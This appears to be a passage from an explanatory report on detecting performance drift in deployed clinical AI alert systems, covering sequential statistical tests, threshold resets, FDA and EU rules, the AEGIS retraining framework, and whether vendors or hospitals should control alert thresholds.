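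If 112 of 560 alerts are true, the ordinary interval for PPV runs from about 17% to 23%. The confidence sequence runs from about 15% to 26%, so it does not yet rule out a PPV of 25%. If the observed PPV stayed at 20%, ruling out 25% would take about 920 alerts, or 13 weeks.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses confidence sequences to avoid alarms over harmless shifts. The method compares a model's error on new data with its error on the source data, and raises an alarm only if the increase is clearly larger than a chosen tolerance. For example, if validation showed a PPV of at least 24% and a hospital tolerates a drop of three points, the method raises an alarm when an interval in the confidence sequence for the current PPV lies entirely below 21%.

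If the PPV halved to 12.5%, detecting the drop would typically take about 240 alerts. If it fell to 20%, one percentage point below the tolerated level, detection would take about 26,500 alerts, or seven years at ten a day. A hospital that considers 20% unacceptable would need a smaller tolerance or a CUSUM.

An average since launch can also hide a recent decline. After a year at 25% and eight weeks at 20%, the overall PPV is still 24.3%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) addresses this by building one confidence sequence forwards from the start and another backwards from the latest case. The method signals a change if the two ever fail to overlap. The expected detection delay is shorter for more harmful shifts.

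*WATCH* (2025) uses similar bets to test whether new cases still fit the old data after allowing for covariate shift. In the unweighted version of such a test, each new case gets a misfit score once its outcome is known, and its p-value is the share of cases so far that fit at least as badly. If nothing has changed, every p-value is equally likely. A simple bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.5/√p, so a case among the worst-fitting 1% multiplies it by at least 5, while a case with a p-value above 0.25 shrinks it by at most half. If nothing changes, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1%.

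Like the reweighted conformal cutoff, *WATCH* adds weights for how much more common each kind of patient has become. A moderate change in the patient mix then need not cause an alarm, but a change in the risk for the same inputs still can. An alarm shows that the old data no longer describe the new cases, but the hospital would have to measure separately how far the PPV has fallen.

### From an alarm to a new threshold

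An alarm is a reason to investigate, and the data feed is the quickest thing to check. Within hours, staff can look for missing inputs, changed units and recent software updates. If inputs are missing, as they were at the Boston hospital that changed its record software, staff should repair the feed first.

If the feed is sound, the hospital should confirm the harm using alerts issued after the alarm. The alerts that triggered the alarm are likely to make performance look worse than it is, because a run of bad luck makes an alarm more likely. The number of alerts can help explain a fall in PPV. Suppose the system used to produce ten alerts a day, of which 2.5 were true, giving a PPV of 25%. If it still produces ten but only two are true, the PPV has fallen to 20% and the disease may have become rarer. If it produces 12.5, of which 2.5 are true, the PPV is also 20%, but the extra false alerts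 suggest that scores have risen among healthy patients.

The hospital then has to decide whether to pause the alerts in the meantime. At a PPV of 20%, a pause spares staff eight false alerts a day, but they also lose two true ones. That would do more harm than good if the alerts are for a treatable emergency that staff are otherwise unlikely to notice. The hospital could instead return to an earlier version, or page staff only about the highest scores and send the rest to a list for a nurse to review.

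A hospital can easily test a higher threshold on stored scores because it already knows what happened to the patients it would still flag. A lower threshold adds patients who did not trigger an alert before, so the hospital needs to find out what happened to them and whether staff can handle the extra work. In either case, it should test the new threshold silently on fresh patients before release.

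According to TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*, NYU Langone Health in New York tests each tool silently for months, then shows live alerts to a small group of physicians before full release. The physicians judge whether the alerts are accurate and timely. At release, the hospital should record the version and restart its monitoring with the new expected PPV.

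*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that a hospital name a responsible clinical service and approve its monitoring criteria before deployment, which keeps staff from choosing limits to suit the results.

### Planned changes under US rules

In the United States, a manufacturer may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it changes an authorised medical device. If the FDA authorises a predetermined change control plan in advance, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new submission. The FDA's August 2025 guidance divides the plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

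A threshold change can fall within such a plan if the manufacturer specifies it closely enough. The maker of a mammography system might propose to reset the threshold after each scanner software update, within a range from 0.2 to 0.5, and to release the new value only if it passes a sensitivity test on separate data. Both Scottish thresholds, 0.27 and 0.43, fall within that range. The manufacturer could not use the plan to turn a system authorised to assist radiologists into one that dismisses mammograms without a radiologist reading them, because that would change the system's intended use.

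Under the guidance, a plan should also state whether a change will apply to every copy of the device or differ between sites, so it can include local thresholds. But the plan belongs to the manufacturer, so a hospital that wants to change the threshold on its own can do so only within any adjustable range the authorised device offers.

According to *ClinGuard* (2026), the plan requires manufacturers to list their authorised changes before shipping. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* adds that the guidance calls for justified reference standards and test data that developers keep separate from their other data. This separation makes it harder for a new threshold to pass by luck.

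The FDA guidance does not specify how large a fall in sensitivity or PPV should trigger an update. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, including how to detect and respond to drift, but this request created no new duties.

Reports of individual injuries are a poor substitute for such measurements. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 943 adverse-event reports on 823 AI devices in the FDA's database. Gradual loss of accuracy does not count as an adverse event, so the database can't show it. For example, a fall in PPV from 25% to 20% might never produce a report.

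In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a Paragon Health Institute paper, Coleman (2025) proposes inspecting how devices perform after deployment when there are objective concerns about their consistency. This would cost less than inspecting every AI device the FDA has authorised, of which there were more than 1,500 by June 2026. However, objective concerns are difficult to find if hospitals don't measure error rates.

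Some important alerts are also outside this system. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) says that Epic's sepsis model had no FDA clearance and that only hospitals oversaw it. A change control plan would therefore not have governed Michigan's threshold of 6.

### Planned changes under EU rules

The European Union's Medical Devices Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor devices on the market, including medical AI. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the instructions must state that level and how the provider measured it. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on performance after release. Neither article sets a minimum sensitivity or PPV.

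These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. The Medical Devices Regulation continues to apply in the meantime.

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification can require a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a continuously learning system if the provider planned and documented them at the initial assessment. For any system, the Act's definition of a substantial modification covers only changes the provider did not plan for at that stage. A provider that expects to reset thresholds therefore has good reason to document the range and the test beforehand. Afdideh and colleagues caution that "substantial modification" is still an ambiguous term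 and that no EU law has yet created an equivalent of the FDA's plans.

Article 26 will also require hospitals that use high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the logs are meant to let regulators evaluate a system after release. Six months may be too short for a rare outcome. A ward that needs eight months to find 138 true cases would have to keep its logs longer to check the system's sensitivity.

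A hospital that makes a substantial modification can take on the provider's legal duties. This could discourage hospitals from changing a badly placed threshold unless the provider's documentation already allows the change.

### AEGIS

The Karolinska Institute in Sweden has published explicit rules for such changes. Afdideh and colleagues designed AEGIS for use each time a manufacturer retrains a model. It checks separately whether the new version is fit for release and whether the version already in use is still safe, so it can approve the new version and raise an alarm about the old one at the same time.

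To judge a new version, AEGIS uses a benchmark that nobody may use for training. In the sepsis test, Afdideh and colleagues used these rules, checked from the top, with the alarm running in parallel:

| Output | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 65% |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 66%, specificity below 60%, or sensitivity more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved version |
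| Conditional approval | Between 30% and 70% of the inputs have changed, or there is a concern about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above |
| Alarm about the version in use | Performance on new data is too low or well below the benchmark result, or more than 90% of the inputs have changed |

The percentage of changed inputs comes from Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests with a Bonferroni correction. As written, the rules have a gap, because neither the drift alarm nor the rule for conditional approval would apply if 80% of the inputs had changed.

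The researchers ran 11 rounds on intensive-care records from 20,336 patients at one hospital, with added data from another hospital and some deliberately corrupted data. AEGIS approved eight versions and gave each of the other three decisions once. It raised two alarms. One came with the rejection, so there was no safe version to release and the old one was also in doubt. A simpler system with only the 65% floor would have caught just the rejected version.

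These results mostly confirm that the software follows its rules, because the researchers created the later problems to trigger particular decisions. They also show how much depends on the limits:

| Version | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | AUROC | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 5 | 75.3% | 7.1% | 0.924 | Approve |
| Round 7 | 70.2% | 5.0% | 0.922 | Clinical review |
| Round 9 | 82.4% | 14.4% | 0.919 | Approve |
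| Round 10 | 42.8% | 0.1% | 0.912 | Reject, with alarm |

AEGIS approved the version from round 9 although its false-positive rate was twice that of the round 5 version. About 9% of the hospital's patients in this dataset had sepsis. At that prevalence, the positive predictive value would have fallen from about 51% in round 5 to 36% in round 9. A specificity floor of 60% allows a false-positive rate of up to 40%, so alerts could overwhelm a ward long before specificity fell below the floor.

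The round 7 version went to clinical review because its sensitivity was 2.1 percentage points below the first version's, a difference of about eight of the roughly 360 sepsis cases in the benchmark. A difference this small is a reasonable trigger for review, but it is not firm evidence that the model got worse.

The version from round 10 ranked patients almost as well as the others but caught fewer than half of the sepsis cases. Its threshold was the main problem. AEGIS had retrained the model and chosen the threshold on a pool of 48,994 records, 25,000 of which came from a deliberately corrupted batch. Rejecting this version was right, but a threshold chosen on clean data could probably have restored much of the sensitivity without retraining. The experiment also kept each new batch in the training pool whatever the decision, so the corrupted records could have damaged the next version too.

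A more informative test used real differences between two hospitals. Afdideh and colleagues drew 100 batches of each size from each hospital and counted how often at least 30% of the inputs had changed. This 30% cutoff flagged 11% of the other hospital's batches when they contained 200 patients and all of them when they contained 500. It raised no false alarms on batches from the original hospital. A ward with 20 admissions a day would need 25 days to collect 500 patients.

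The researchers also applied AEGIS, with a smaller set of decisions, to a model that outlines brain tumours on scans. From round 8 on, it rejected every version for doing worse on the benchmark than the best released version. One rejected version scored 0.707 on the benchmark, compared with 0.742 for the released version, on a scale where 1 is a perfect outline. But it scored 0.931 on the newest scans, higher than any earlier version had scored on its own new scans. Whether the rejection was right depends on whether future scans will be more like the benchmark or the newest scans. A fixed benchmark prevents gradual decline, but it can also favour versions that work best for the kinds of patients the hospital no longer sees.

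Afdideh and colleagues call all their limits illustrative, and they have not tried AEGIS in a working hospital. The AEGIS drift score can't detect concept shift. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία* correctly describes AEGIS as decision support, not an approval authority, since manufacturers and regulators remain responsible for the decision.

### How many hospitals check

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues reported in 2025 that 65% of American hospitals in a 2023 national survey used predictive models, and that 61% of those hospitals had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own patients. An evaluation may be a single check before launch, so the share of hospitals that monitor their models continuously could be much lower.

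Evidence about continuous monitoring is limited. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved clinicians during development and testing, but none described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The headline overstates this finding, because a study can omit oversight that exists, and 12 published projects can't represent all hospitals.

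*Clinical AI Beyond Development* found only a few studies with strong evidence from live monitoring, mostly from high-income countries and from radiology and other technically mature services. In TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026*, Ashish Atreja, a former chief information officer at UC Davis Health, says that most organisations cannot monitor models continuously. His opinion is informed, but he now runs a health AI company and so has a commercial interest.

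Outsiders can struggle even to find the systems that need monitoring. Newsbeast describes a study of 1,546 software entries in the EU's medical device database. The researchers identified 386 products that used AI, but they could tell this from the database alone for only 28 of them.

### Who should control the threshold

When a fault affects every site, a vendor can detect it much faster than a single hospital can. If 50 hospitals each produce ten alerts a day, together they produce 560 in just over a day, while one hospital would take 56 days. But if the PPV falls from 25% to 20% at only one of them, the pooled PPV falls by 0.1 points, and a vendor that watched only the pooled PPV would miss the change.

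Hospitals have information that the vendor lacks. They know when a ward's patient mix changes or a laboratory replaces a machine, what the patients' outcomes were, and how many alerts their nurses can answer. But the vendor may be the only one who knows that an update has changed how the model processes an input.

Vendors also have a commercial reason to blame problems on the customer's choice of threshold, while a hospital may raise a threshold to save staff time even though more cases will be missed. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) argues that responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI is often unclear, and uses Epic's sepsis model as one example. If the contract doesn't assign this responsibility, each side can assume that the other is checking.

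The most workable arrangement is for the vendor to control the model and the hospital to control the threshold within a range the vendor has tested. The vendor should announce every change to the model or its inputs, and the hospital should be able to delay an update or switch off the alerts without the vendor's permission. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* likewise leaves local authorisation with the hospital and advises it to keep its own record of the version in use.

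Local control of the threshold is only useful to a hospital that can measure its error rates. A small hospital with one alert a day would need about 18 months to collect 560 alerts, and it could be using a bad threshold the whole time. It would do better to pool outcomes with similar hospitals, or have the vendor analyse them separately by site, while keeping the power to switch the alerts off.
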